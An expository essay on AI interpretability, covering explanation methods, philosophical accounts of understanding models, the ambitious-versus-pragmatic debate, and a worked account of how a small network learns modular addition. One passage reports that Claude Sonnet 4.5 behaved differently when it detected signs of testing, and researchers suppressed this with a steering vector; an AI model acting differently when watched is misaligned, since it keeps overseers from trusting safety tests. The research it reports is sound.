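# Explaining AI models for scientific study and for teaching

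## Models, behaviour and the ways of explaining them

An explanation of an AI model is an account of how a trained system produces its outputs. Such accounts are needed because engineers choose only the general form of a network and a procedure for training it. Training then determines the details, which nobody wrote and perhaps nobody has examined. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Researchers study trained models to recover some of those details. Teachers use explanations, and models simple enough to inspect, to show students how AI systems behave. Both groups face the problem that readers may learn nothing from a true account of a model or feel well informed by a false one.

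### A classifier that sorts photographs

Hilke, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Breakable Machine*, describe a program they made for a classroom game for learners aged 10 to 15. The program is a classifier that sorts photographs under labels such as "astronaut", "doctor" and "bear". Its training data are photographs that already have the right label. The classifier is a network of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers giving the colour of each pixel, and passes through the layers. Each connection between two neurons has a number called its weight.

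A neuron does elementary arithmetic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a photograph classifier, neuron by neuron. Each neuron in this model multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its connections, then adds up the products and a constant. It passes on the total if the total is positive and passes on zero otherwise. In symbols, a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and a is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and the constant, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every photograph. The last layer produces a confidence score for each label, and these scores are the model's output.

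Training starts from weights that sort photographs no better than guessing. The procedure compares the model's scores with the correct labels, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The trained model's behaviour is the outputs it gives across all possible inputs, including photographs nobody has tried yet. A test can cover only some of these inputs, and two models that score alike on it may compute their answers quite differently.

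In the classroom game, the classifier labels an empty glass in front of the camera "astronaut" with high confidence. Its designers could print out every weight, and the weights and the photograph together would determine the wrong answer exactly, but they would still not know why the classifier gave it. They suggest that the error comes from the training data, in which every astronaut wears a round glass visor. This is plausible, but Hilke and colleagues offer it only as a guess. A classifier that relied on round glass and one that relied on the whole spacesuit would both do well on ordinary pictures of astronauts.

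Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that nothing is missing from the printout. They say that a complicated explanation may be hard to understand but is still an explanation, and that neural networks are already explainable by the usual philosophical accounts of explanation. They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. This seems a fair use of words, but it settles little in practice, since people who ask why the glass became an astronaut want the explanation they can understand better.

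That version is hard to produce partly because present-day networks are so large. They have billions of weights, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. Another difficulty is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect something a person can name, such as edges and curves in the early layers and dog heads in later ones. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no hidden feature that these have in common. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations at once.

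### What a language model does

The same vocabulary applies to language models, nearly all of which are now transformers, a type of network that handles a text as a sequence of small pieces. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model small enough to run in a web browser. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's place in the text.

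The model then applies a stack of identical blocks, each with two parts. Attention passes information between positions. For every token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then blends their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the numbers at each position separately.

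Both halves add their results to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write this as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the numbers at layer ℓ are

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h₀ is the embedding and each later term is what one attention or MLP step contributed. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one of them out and see what difference that makes.

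After the last block, the model turns the total at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the procedure again. During training, the "correct label" is the token that came next in some existing text. This description does not explain why a model gives any particular answer.

### Readable models and explanations made afterwards

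An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow, such as a decision tree. A decision tree for identifying leaves works like a flowchart, in which a question about the leaf's edge leads to a question about its shape, and so on down to a name. *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education* (Whyte, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), a review of 84 school studies, mentions a curriculum in which students look for features in pictures of leaves and then write a decision tree by hand.

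The photograph classifier can't be read directly as the leaf tree can, so explaining it takes a separate method, applied once the model exists. The result is called a post-hoc explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one well-known method, LIME, which takes a single prediction and fits a simple, readable model that imitates the classifier on inputs close to that one. The simple model is called a surrogate because people read it in place of the classifier. Unlike the leaf tree, which does the sorting itself, a surrogate only imitates the model being explained, so somebody has to check how well the two match.

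The boundary between readable and opaque models is less firm than the leaf example suggests. The k-nearest-neighbours method labels a new case by copying the labels of the most similar stored cases. The review by Whyte and colleagues treats it as a transparent model, but one of the school studies they cite calls it a black box. Readability also depends on size, since a formula that is easy to take in with three terms is hard to take in with thousands. Even a readable model leaves some questions open. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Teaching about AI explainability* points out that a student can see on a graph how a regression curve treats a given case without learning why the curve lies where it does.

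Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the label on the picture of the glass. A global explanation accounts for the model as a whole, for instance by stating what the classifier treats as an astronaut in any photograph. A decision tree provides both, since a single path accounts for one leaf and the entire tree accounts for all of them. With an opaque model, a person has to infer the global explanation from local ones. Ribeiro and colleagues try to do this by selecting representative predictions that do not repeat one another and explaining each. These predictions are only a sample of the model's behaviour, so they can leave out cases like the picture of the glass.

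The literature uses "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" loosely. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) calls a model interpretable when its mathematical form is transparent and lets people understand its behaviour. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) says that authors often use the three words interchangeably, and then applies "interpretability" mainly to post-hoc explanations, which is nearly the opposite of the first paper's usage.

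### The main tools

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an input that a method scores as important to the output. It can help show where in a photograph the evidence for a label lies. A common method works backwards from the output to estimate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The classroom game uses a coarser method that scores the image on a seven-by-seven grid. For one picture with the label "doctor", it highlights a white shirt, a string and a pen in a pocket.

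Feature attribution assigns each feature of an input a number for its share in the output. The features may be pixels, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan form. Researchers use attribution to find out how much each feature counted towards an answer, but they can't learn from it what the model did with those features to reach the answer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information. For example, researchers could record the activations in a middle layer of the photograph classifier and train a probe to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but Barez and colleagues stress that the later layers may never use it.

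Researchers use ablation to test whether a model depends on a particular part. They remove the part, or replace its activations with zeros, an average or values from a different input, and run the model again. They then subtract the model's new score from its original score. A large difference shows that the part mattered for that input. A small difference is harder to interpret, because another part may have performed the same function.

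A circuit is a small part of a network, made up of components and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Olah and colleagues describe how InceptionV1 builds a car detector from units that detect windows and wheels. OpenAI describes a circuit in a small language model trained on Python code, where a string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The proposed circuit detects the type of the opening mark, copies that information forward by attention and predicts the matching closing mark. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

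Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the units that best describe a model's activations, because some neurons have several unrelated meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activations by adding together a few entries from a very long list. In symbols, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activations, D is the list, and z gives the amount of each entry, with nearly all amounts zero. If one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, researchers hope to find a separate entry for each.

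Barez and colleagues rank these methods by the strength of the claim each can support. Attribution and probing locate relevant information, but establishing how a computation produces a behaviour requires intervention, such as ablation and circuit testing. Methods that support stronger claims also require more computing and more of researchers' time.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a neural network has no single correct explanation. The right type of description depends on whether someone wants to describe what the model does, predict what it will do with new inputs or control it. This does not make every explanation acceptable. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) makes a sensible distinction between adequate understanding, which varies with the person, the object and the purpose, and truth,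 which does not depend on anyone's preferences.

Researchers want to understand the mechanism behind a model's behaviour, which would give them some grounds for predicting what the model will do outside the tests. Many of them are motivated by safety. Barez and colleagues also mention curiosity and the appeal of studying a system whose internal states, unlike a brain's, are easy to observe and alter. They add the hope of learning from the model, since a network trained on chess or Go may have found solutions its developers did not anticipate. A researcher with these aims can accept an explanation that is long, technical and limited to one narrow behaviour.

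A teacher does not usually need to know exactly what caused the astronaut in the glass. Hilke and colleagues want students to notice that a confident answer need not be correct, that an irrelevant prop can change the result, and that people chose the training data. A classifier that made different mistakes would work as well, because the lesson is about AI systems in general. Their paper describes the game's design and reports no measurements of what students learned. Teachers, unlike most researchers, can also choose a model because it is simple. Of the 84 studies that Whyte and colleagues reviewed, 57 used only one kind of system. Of those 57, 36 used data-driven systems that students could inspect, and 20 used opaque models.

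Someone who has been refused a bank loan is interested in that one decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two things this person may want: recourse, meaning guidance on how to get a better decision next time, and grounds for contesting the decision already made. The usual explanation is a counterfactual, which states what change in the input would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. This is useful for recourse, but Huang and Grote argue that it helps much less with contesting the decision, because a counterfactual is a poor tool for finding any error in the data or computation that caused the refusal.

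*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a counterfactual need not describe the inside of the model. It also describes a bank in India, where the central bank's code requires lenders to state in writing the main reasons for refusing a loan. If the bank's credit model combines several hundred decision trees, each tree may be readable even though the combination is not, and the bank must decide what to put in its refusal letter.

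Regulators are concerned with the model as a whole, across everyone it affects. Huang and Grote call this justification. They assign it to experts and hold that the public is entitled to an assurance that the experts have done it. According to *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), regulators rely on documented evidence and audit trails to check fairness and legal compliance. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality this requires can clash with the simplicity that users want. Circuits are of little use to regulators at present. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists the study of internal mechanisms as a tool for researchers that is too immature for compliance work.

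Students and teachers also encounter a different kind of explanation, in software that advises students or makes predictions about them. A tutoring program may show a student why it rates her mastery of a skill as it does, and an early-warning system may give reasons for predicting that she will fail physics. These explanations are meant to help people act on the software's advice, and a student can follow them for years without learning anything about how AI works. They help teach about AI only when someone uses them for that purpose. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires to Finish and Avoid Loss in Tutored Practice* (2024) cites work that suggests one way to do this. In that work, middle-school students understood AI models better when they changed the inputs themselves and watched what happened to the outputs.

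## What it is to understand a model

An explanation is something one person offers another, such as a sentence, a diagram or a formula, and the other person may or may not gain understanding from it. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) treats a scientific explanation, to a first approximation, as an answer to why something is the case. If somebody asks why a window shattered, "a rock hit it" is an explanation even if the listener doesn't understand it.

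A person can have an explanation without understanding. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A student who has learned that carbon dioxide causes global warming can give the right answer when asked, but she does not understand why the planet warms until she has some picture of the greenhouse effect. It also seems possible to understand without having an explanation. An orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, can show people why a planet sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, even if they cannot put the reason into words.

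Feeling that one has understood something is a poor guide to whether one has. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), cites a warning that the same feeling has accompanied explanations that explain very little by present standards. Many philosophers therefore judge understanding by ability. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski say that people understand a thing when they can tell what would have happened if circumstances had been different, and how to bring about a change they want. Alison Hills says that someone who understands why p is true can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, infer p from its cause, and infer the cause from p. She can also make the last two inferences in slightly different cases. These abilities come in degrees, and other people can test for them.

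### Understanding a model and understanding the world with one

Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained an ensemble of 32 neural networks to forecast the weather, using past weather data and almost no meteorology. The forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Suppose one of these networks predicts a thunderstorm, and the storm arrives. Somebody who wants to understand the model may ask why it predicted the storm, and the answer will involve weights, activations and training data. Somebody else, who hopes the model will help them understand the world, may ask why there was a storm. That answer will involve warm air and moisture.

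The two kinds of understanding are easy to confuse because both involve the same network. Räz distinguishes them by what needs explaining. The first explains the trained model, its input-output behaviour or the training procedure, and the second explains the data or the system they came from. Only the first matters for the classifier that labelled a glass "astronaut", since nobody uses it to learn about astronauts.

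### Three people who know something about a model

OpenAI's small language model that matches quotation marks in Python code makes a good test. Imagine three people who each know something about it.

The first has memorised a table of the model's output for every possible piece of code. No real person could do this, but she never makes a wrong prediction. She can even answer some what-if questions, such as whether the closing quotation mark would have been double if the opening one had been. But understanding a model takes more than knowing how its outputs change with its inputs, and she has no idea what produces the outputs. If an engineer deleted one connection in the model, some of her entries would become false, and she could not say which.

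The second person has a full list of the weights and knows how they fit together. He can cross out a connection and recalculate, so with enough patience he can answer every question that the first person can't. But each answer takes a complete calculation and doesn't help him with the next. De Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to people who can see its consequences in outline without calculating exactly, and this man can't do that. Beisbart discusses a scientist who gets her what-if answers by running a network, and objects that any understanding then belongs to the scientist and the computer together. The same objection applies to a man who works through a list with a pencil. Erasmus and colleagues would say that he has an explanation, and perhaps he does, but he doesn't understand it.

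The third person has a short, correct account of the circuit that OpenAI found. She expects the model to choose wrong marks if someone disables the step that copies the type of the opening mark forward, and to end with a double mark if someone overwrites "single" with "double" halfway through. She knows far fewer facts than the other two. She can't give the exact probability of any token, she knows nothing about the rest of the model, and she can't say why training produced this circuit. But she understands how the model closes strings, provided she can use her account. If she had only memorized its sentences, she would be no better off than the climate student.

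The three cases suggest a working definition. A person understands a model's behaviour to the extent that she has an explanation of how the model produces it, the explanation is correct in the respects that matter to her questions, and she can use it to work out what would happen if the model's inputs or parts were different.

### Páez's case against explanation

Whether explanations must be correct is controversial. Páez denies that explanations of deep networks can meet the standards of science, and he proposes to stop asking for them. He is arguing against Erasmus and colleagues, who apply four existing philosophical theories of explanation to networks. In the best known of these, Carl Hempel's, an explanation is an argument in which general laws and particular conditions together entail the event being explained. For an image classifier, Erasmus and colleagues substitute the weights and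 architecture for the laws and the pixel values for the conditions, and these together entail the label.

Páez has several objections, which one can arrange as a single argument:

1. Everything in a scientific explanation must be true.
2. On the four theories, an explanation must also cite either general laws or real causal processes.
3. A description of a trained network contains no laws. It is a very long conjunction of particular facts about one artefact, and Hempel expressly denied that such conjunctions are laws.
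4. The description contains no causal processes, because artificial neurons pass numbers to one another and nothing physical. The chips underneath do undergo physical processes, but nobody can match these to the network's operations.
5. Nobody can verify the description anyway, since many different settings of the weights would give equally accurate models.
6. So explanation in the strict sense is out of reach for deep networks.
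7. People want explanations of AI systems in order to understand them, and understanding does not require a wholly true account.
8. So researchers should aim at understanding, and should judge it by how successfully people use what they have been given.

Premise 3 is a good objection to using Hempel's theory, but premise 5 is much weaker. Páez relies on a textbook definition, on which a model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. This definition concerns whether someone could infer the parameters from the data. An engineer who has the file of weights doesn't need to infer them, though an outsider who sees only the outputs cannot work them out. Páez gave a different reason in an earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), which was that many networks are random. But much of that randomness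 occurs during training, and he accepts in his later chapter that a trained network does not behave randomly.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as "causal". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that researchers who study the insides of networks want mechanistic explanations like those biologists give, which describe how organised parts produce a phenomenon. Ablation fits this description well, since a researcher changes a part and the output changes. Páez remarks that a theory of explanation based on what would have happened under different conditions would have suited networks better than the four he attacks. His argument may therefore refute Erasmus and colleagues without ruling out other kinds of explanation.

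### Must an explanation be true?

Premises 1 and 7 raise the more general question of whether understanding can rest on something false. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was actually faulty wiring. The man plainly does not understand why his house burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate a collapsed bridge. Strictly speaking, that theory is false, but it would be absurd to say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse.

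Both judgements seem right, and they are compatible. Newton's physics goes wrong at speeds and scales that don't matter for bridges, while the explanation that blames vandals is wrong about exactly what the man wanted to know. Some philosophers similarly require only the central claims of an account to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls a good scientific model "true enough" for a purpose. A subway map deliberately distorts distances, but it must have the right lines and stations.

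Páez thinks surrogate models can be true enough in this sense. He prefers a surrogate of the whole model, such as a small decision tree, to explanations of single outputs, because the tree shows how the features work together. A loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual how to change the decision, but not why the change would work.

Páez's evidence for surrogates is rather thin. One of his examples is a set of short rule lists for estimating the risk of stroke, but their makers trained them to estimate the risk directly, not to approximate a network, so they don't show whether a surrogate helps anyone understand one. He also cites an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues. The rules in it were at best a partial success by his own standard of successful use, because they helped people identify the factor behind a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new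 situations.

### Success with a false account

People can also use a model successfully while holding a false account of how it works. Suppose a student believes that the photograph classifier recognises astronauts by the whole spacesuit, when it relies on round glass. Her predictions will be right for nearly every picture of an astronaut. She can even get the classifier to mislabel a friend as an astronaut by dressing him in a homemade spacesuit, provided that it has a visor. Páez counts the ability to game a system as a sign of understanding, and she has that ability. But if somebody holds up an empty glass, the classifier will label it an astronaut, which her account would not lead her to expect.

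Ylikoski, whom Páez quotes with approval, says that a person's outward performance determines whether their inner model is correct, not the reverse. On this view, either the student understood the classifier until the glass appeared, or she never understood it, because she would have failed a test that nobody had set. The first answer is hard to believe. The second is better, but it makes understanding depend on performance in all the relevant cases, including those where the model's parts are changed, and no actual series of tests covers them all. It seems more sensible to treat successful use as evidence of understanding, with more varied tests providing stronger evidence.

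Páez saw part of this problem in his 2019 paper. He criticised people who settle for knowing which inputs go with which outputs, because patterns in past data may not hold in future data. He compared this to trusting an oracle. He proposed giving people a surrogate and telling them where it fails. But people usually accept a surrogate because its outputs match the model's, and it may compute them in a quite different way. Somebody who knows only the surrogate can be in the same position as the student with her spacesuit.

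### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often use networks to try to understand something else, such as a disease. In 2022 the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that a network's opacity need not prevent this. In her view, the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares the network to a climate program that has to calculate factorials (n! = 1 × 2 × … × n). A climate scientist doesn't need to know which of several methods the programmers chose, as long as the program calculates correctly. Sullivan also discusses a real network, Deep Patient, which predicts diseases from health records. If it predicts well, and independent evidence connects the entries in the records with the diseases, doctors can learn from it without knowing how it works inside.

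Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that the comparison between computing factorials and a neural network fails. The rule for factorials can be stated in a line, but nobody can state the rule by which a network distinguishes a handwritten 3 from an 8. Listing every case is no substitute, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

Their main point is that Sullivan's claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. In this sense, understanding means grasping connections within a subject, such as which test results go with which diseases, and Deep Patient may well help with that. But understanding why a particular patient has a disease requires something close to the actual explanation, not merely a possible one. A network can predict well by using correlations unrelated to the causes, and its users cannot rule this out unless they know which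 features it relies on.

Sullivan could answer that this is just link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart say that the missing knowledge is about the model itself, specifically how it combines features for any input, and that in practice this ignorance cannot be separated from ignorance about the model's link to the world. This seems right, and it weakens Sullivan's position. If finding out whether a model is properly linked to the world involves finding out what it responds to, then opacity does hinder understanding.

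Beisbart has since worked out what the stronger kind of understanding would take. He imagines a scientist who has trained a network and obtained a correct prediction, but who knows nothing about what the network does with the data. To understand why the predicted event happened, she would have to meet five conditions:

- **E**: she has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the event, contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out irrelevant information.
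- **T**: the explanation is true, or at least fits the facts in central respects.
- **B1**: she accepts it.
- **B2**: she can work with it and draw inferences from it.
- **J**: she has good reason to accept it.

The first difficulty is identifying E, the explanation. The network supplies an argument of sorts: today's measurements are such and such, the atmosphere behaves as the network's function describes, so a storm will come. But the second premise includes no law or cause. A conventional weather simulation does better because its programmers wrote the equations of fluid flow into it. The network may contain an explanation somewhere, but the scientist cannot tell, so she has nothing definite to accept, justify or reason with.

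Beisbart does not think the conditions are impossible to meet. Somebody would have to describe what the network does in terms of laws, causes or mechanisms in the world, and the scientist would have to know this description, have grounds for it and be able to use it. Pablo Lemos and colleagues came close. They trained a network on the observed orbits of the planets, searched for a formula that matched what it had learned, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network so that its connections stood for forces between bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws from the start.

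He is more hopeful about comparing many runs. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a model of the Earth's temperature with and without the human contribution to warming, and it reproduced the observed rise only with that contribution. Their model combined many decision trees, but a network could be used the same way. Such a comparison can reveal a cause only if the model tracks the connection accurately and the altered input is not a proxy for a cause the model omits. Researchers need prior knowledge to judge this, and even then the comparison does not show the mechanism by which the cause acts.

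### Understanding everything, or enough for the task

Researchers who study how neural networks work inside disagree about how fully they should try to understand them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) wants to understand them fully. He accepts that less ambitious approaches may bring benefits sooner. He persists, first, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. He also sees progress, as researchers find circuits that are simpler and match the model more rigorously. His group's work on networks with few connections, which produced the quotation-mark circuit, is one example.

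According to Barez and colleagues, this camp also argues that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden fault or a deceptive process in an unexamined part of the network. They report that Gao would measure progress with tests that start lenient and become stricter as researchers' methods improve. One such test is whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao admits that current tools fall far short of what a complete account would need.

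Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that his team at Google DeepMind had given up this ambition. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for problems expected with later ones. Nanda advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or training a probe, and to design new ones only when these fail. He also leaves room for research driven by curiosity, as long as it has a time limit and the results are checked on a proxy task.

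Nanda had given his reasons in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who introduces him as thinking that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead". In the passages quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda thinks models are too messy for anyone to understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want, but that interpretability has already produced things useful for safety.

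Barez and colleagues give an example of success on this approach. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs that it was being tested, which made safety tests hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations connected with this. They suppressed it by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, while the model ran, so they could observe how the model behaved without it. They did not fully explain how the model recognised a test, and their purpose did not require it. A researcher with Gao's aims would regard that as the main question and consider it still open.

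Critics of the pragmatic approach fear that researchers will pursue task performance at the expense of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that work on a model's insides now has to compete with methods that ignore them and need fewer resources, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is a fair point about great discoveries, but it doesn't help funders choose among many unpromising projects.

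The ambitious approach has its own difficulty, since it is unclear what a complete account would be. The settings researchers choose for sparse autoencoders affect whether they get a few broad features or many narrow ones, and they have no principled way to choose. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no single correct division. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and the best choice depends on what they want to know. Gao's aim could still be achievable, because an account at one level might cover everything the model does, but it would be complete only for the questions that can be answered at that level.

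*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both Gao and Nanda, says that each side is right about something important and misses something. Barez and colleagues would choose an approach according to its purpose. They recommend the pragmatic approach to people who need a safety measure soon, and the ambitious one to people who want to guarantee in the long run that a model contains no harmful behaviour. That guarantee does seem to require an account of the whole model, since the fault could be anywhere. But most of the ambitious approach's results so far come from small, controlled settings, and nobody knows whether they will carry over to the largest models.

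## How a small network learns modular addition

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, has become a standard task for people trying to explain a small network completely. In 2023 researchers published what looked like a full account of how one network does it, which they had tested in several ways. By the end of 2025 another group had overturned part of that account.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

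*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires a mechanistic explanation of a network to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network alone. A chatbot is a larger system built around a language model, and it may search the web or write out reasoning before it answers. Someone who explains an answer by citing that reasoning is explaining the whole system. An explanation is ontic if the things it mentions exist in the network. "The classifier believes that astronauts are round" might help a student predict some labels, but as far as anyone knows, no part of the network corresponds to such a belief.

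A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. It isn't enough to report a correlation, cite a general law, or say what a part is for, such as that the heart's purpose is to pump blood. Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be wrong. OpenAI's account of how a small model closes quotation marks is falsifiable because it would have been wrong if the model had still closed strings correctly without the circuit it describes.

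According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation should match the network's outputs and also give values close to the network's actual activations at each layer.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should look for such explanations as biologists do. Biologists combine many instruments, break a function into smaller functions, look for the part that performs each one, and try to rule out rival explanations. Kästner and Crook think researchers won't discover how a trained network is organised by applying ready-made tools one at a time. They compare such tools to EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain but can't show the brain's structure.

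Their main example is the work of Olah's team on InceptionV1, the photograph classifier. The team sorted the neurons in its first five layers by what they responded to, and some seemed to detect curves. To check whether these neurons detected only a few particular curved objects, the team tried artificial images and found that they responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled in. The team then traced the connections back towards the input and saw simple edge detectors combining into line detectors, and line detectors into curve detectors. Finally, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand from their description, and it responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the team could describe it in a few sentences.

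Kästner and Crook admit that such work is slow, but they think it is worth doing because it leads to better predictions. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not led anyone to expect this, and a saliency map would have shown only that the label mattered. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and suggests where to expect others. The argument is persuasive, but Kästner and Crook want explanations of how whole systems work, and neither of their examples provides one. Modular addition is simple enough that researchers could attempt such an explanation for a network that performs it.

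### Addition that wraps around

Adding two numbers modulo n means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. On a clock, n is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. If n is 7, the answer to 5 + 4 is 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received each number as an arbitrary token, with no sign that 5 comes after 4 or that the tokens were numbers at all.

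The network soon answered every training question correctly but still did badly on the others, which suggested that it had only memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training questions, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this late, sudden generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. It is puzzling because the network already had a perfect score on the training questions. The finished network can't be using a list of memorised answers, since such a list wouldn't help with questions it had never seen.

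### Numbers as points on a circle

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n is an angle, not a weight. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle. On a clock face, n is 12 and k is 1.

With n = 7 and k = 1, each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. These angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2.

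The network doesn't have the angles themselves, however. Its embedding gives the coordinates of each point, which are cos(wa) and sin(wa). To get from these to the coordinates of the sum, it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, the first gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is about −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9°.

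The network must then give every possible answer c a score. On this account the score is cos(w(a+b−c)), which has its largest value, 1, when c is the right answer. The network can compute it by multiplying the two coordinates of the sum by fixed weights, because

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by very little. With n = 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies and adds up the scores. A different frequency puts different numbers next to each other. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the closest rivals on the circle with k = 14 are 8 away from the right answer, and on the circle with k = 35 they are 42 away. Only the right answer does well on all the circles. The effect is easy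 to see with n = 7, where three frequencies exist. These are the scores for 5 + 4:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

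### The evidence for the circles

Any list of 113 values is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each frequency the list contains. When n is 113, there are 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found only six in more than negligible amounts in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used only five of those, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Such a pattern would be very unlikely to arise by chance among arbitrary tokens.

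The same five frequencies also appeared at the output end of the network. The weights that turn neuron activity into scores reduce almost exactly to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance in the activity. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores.

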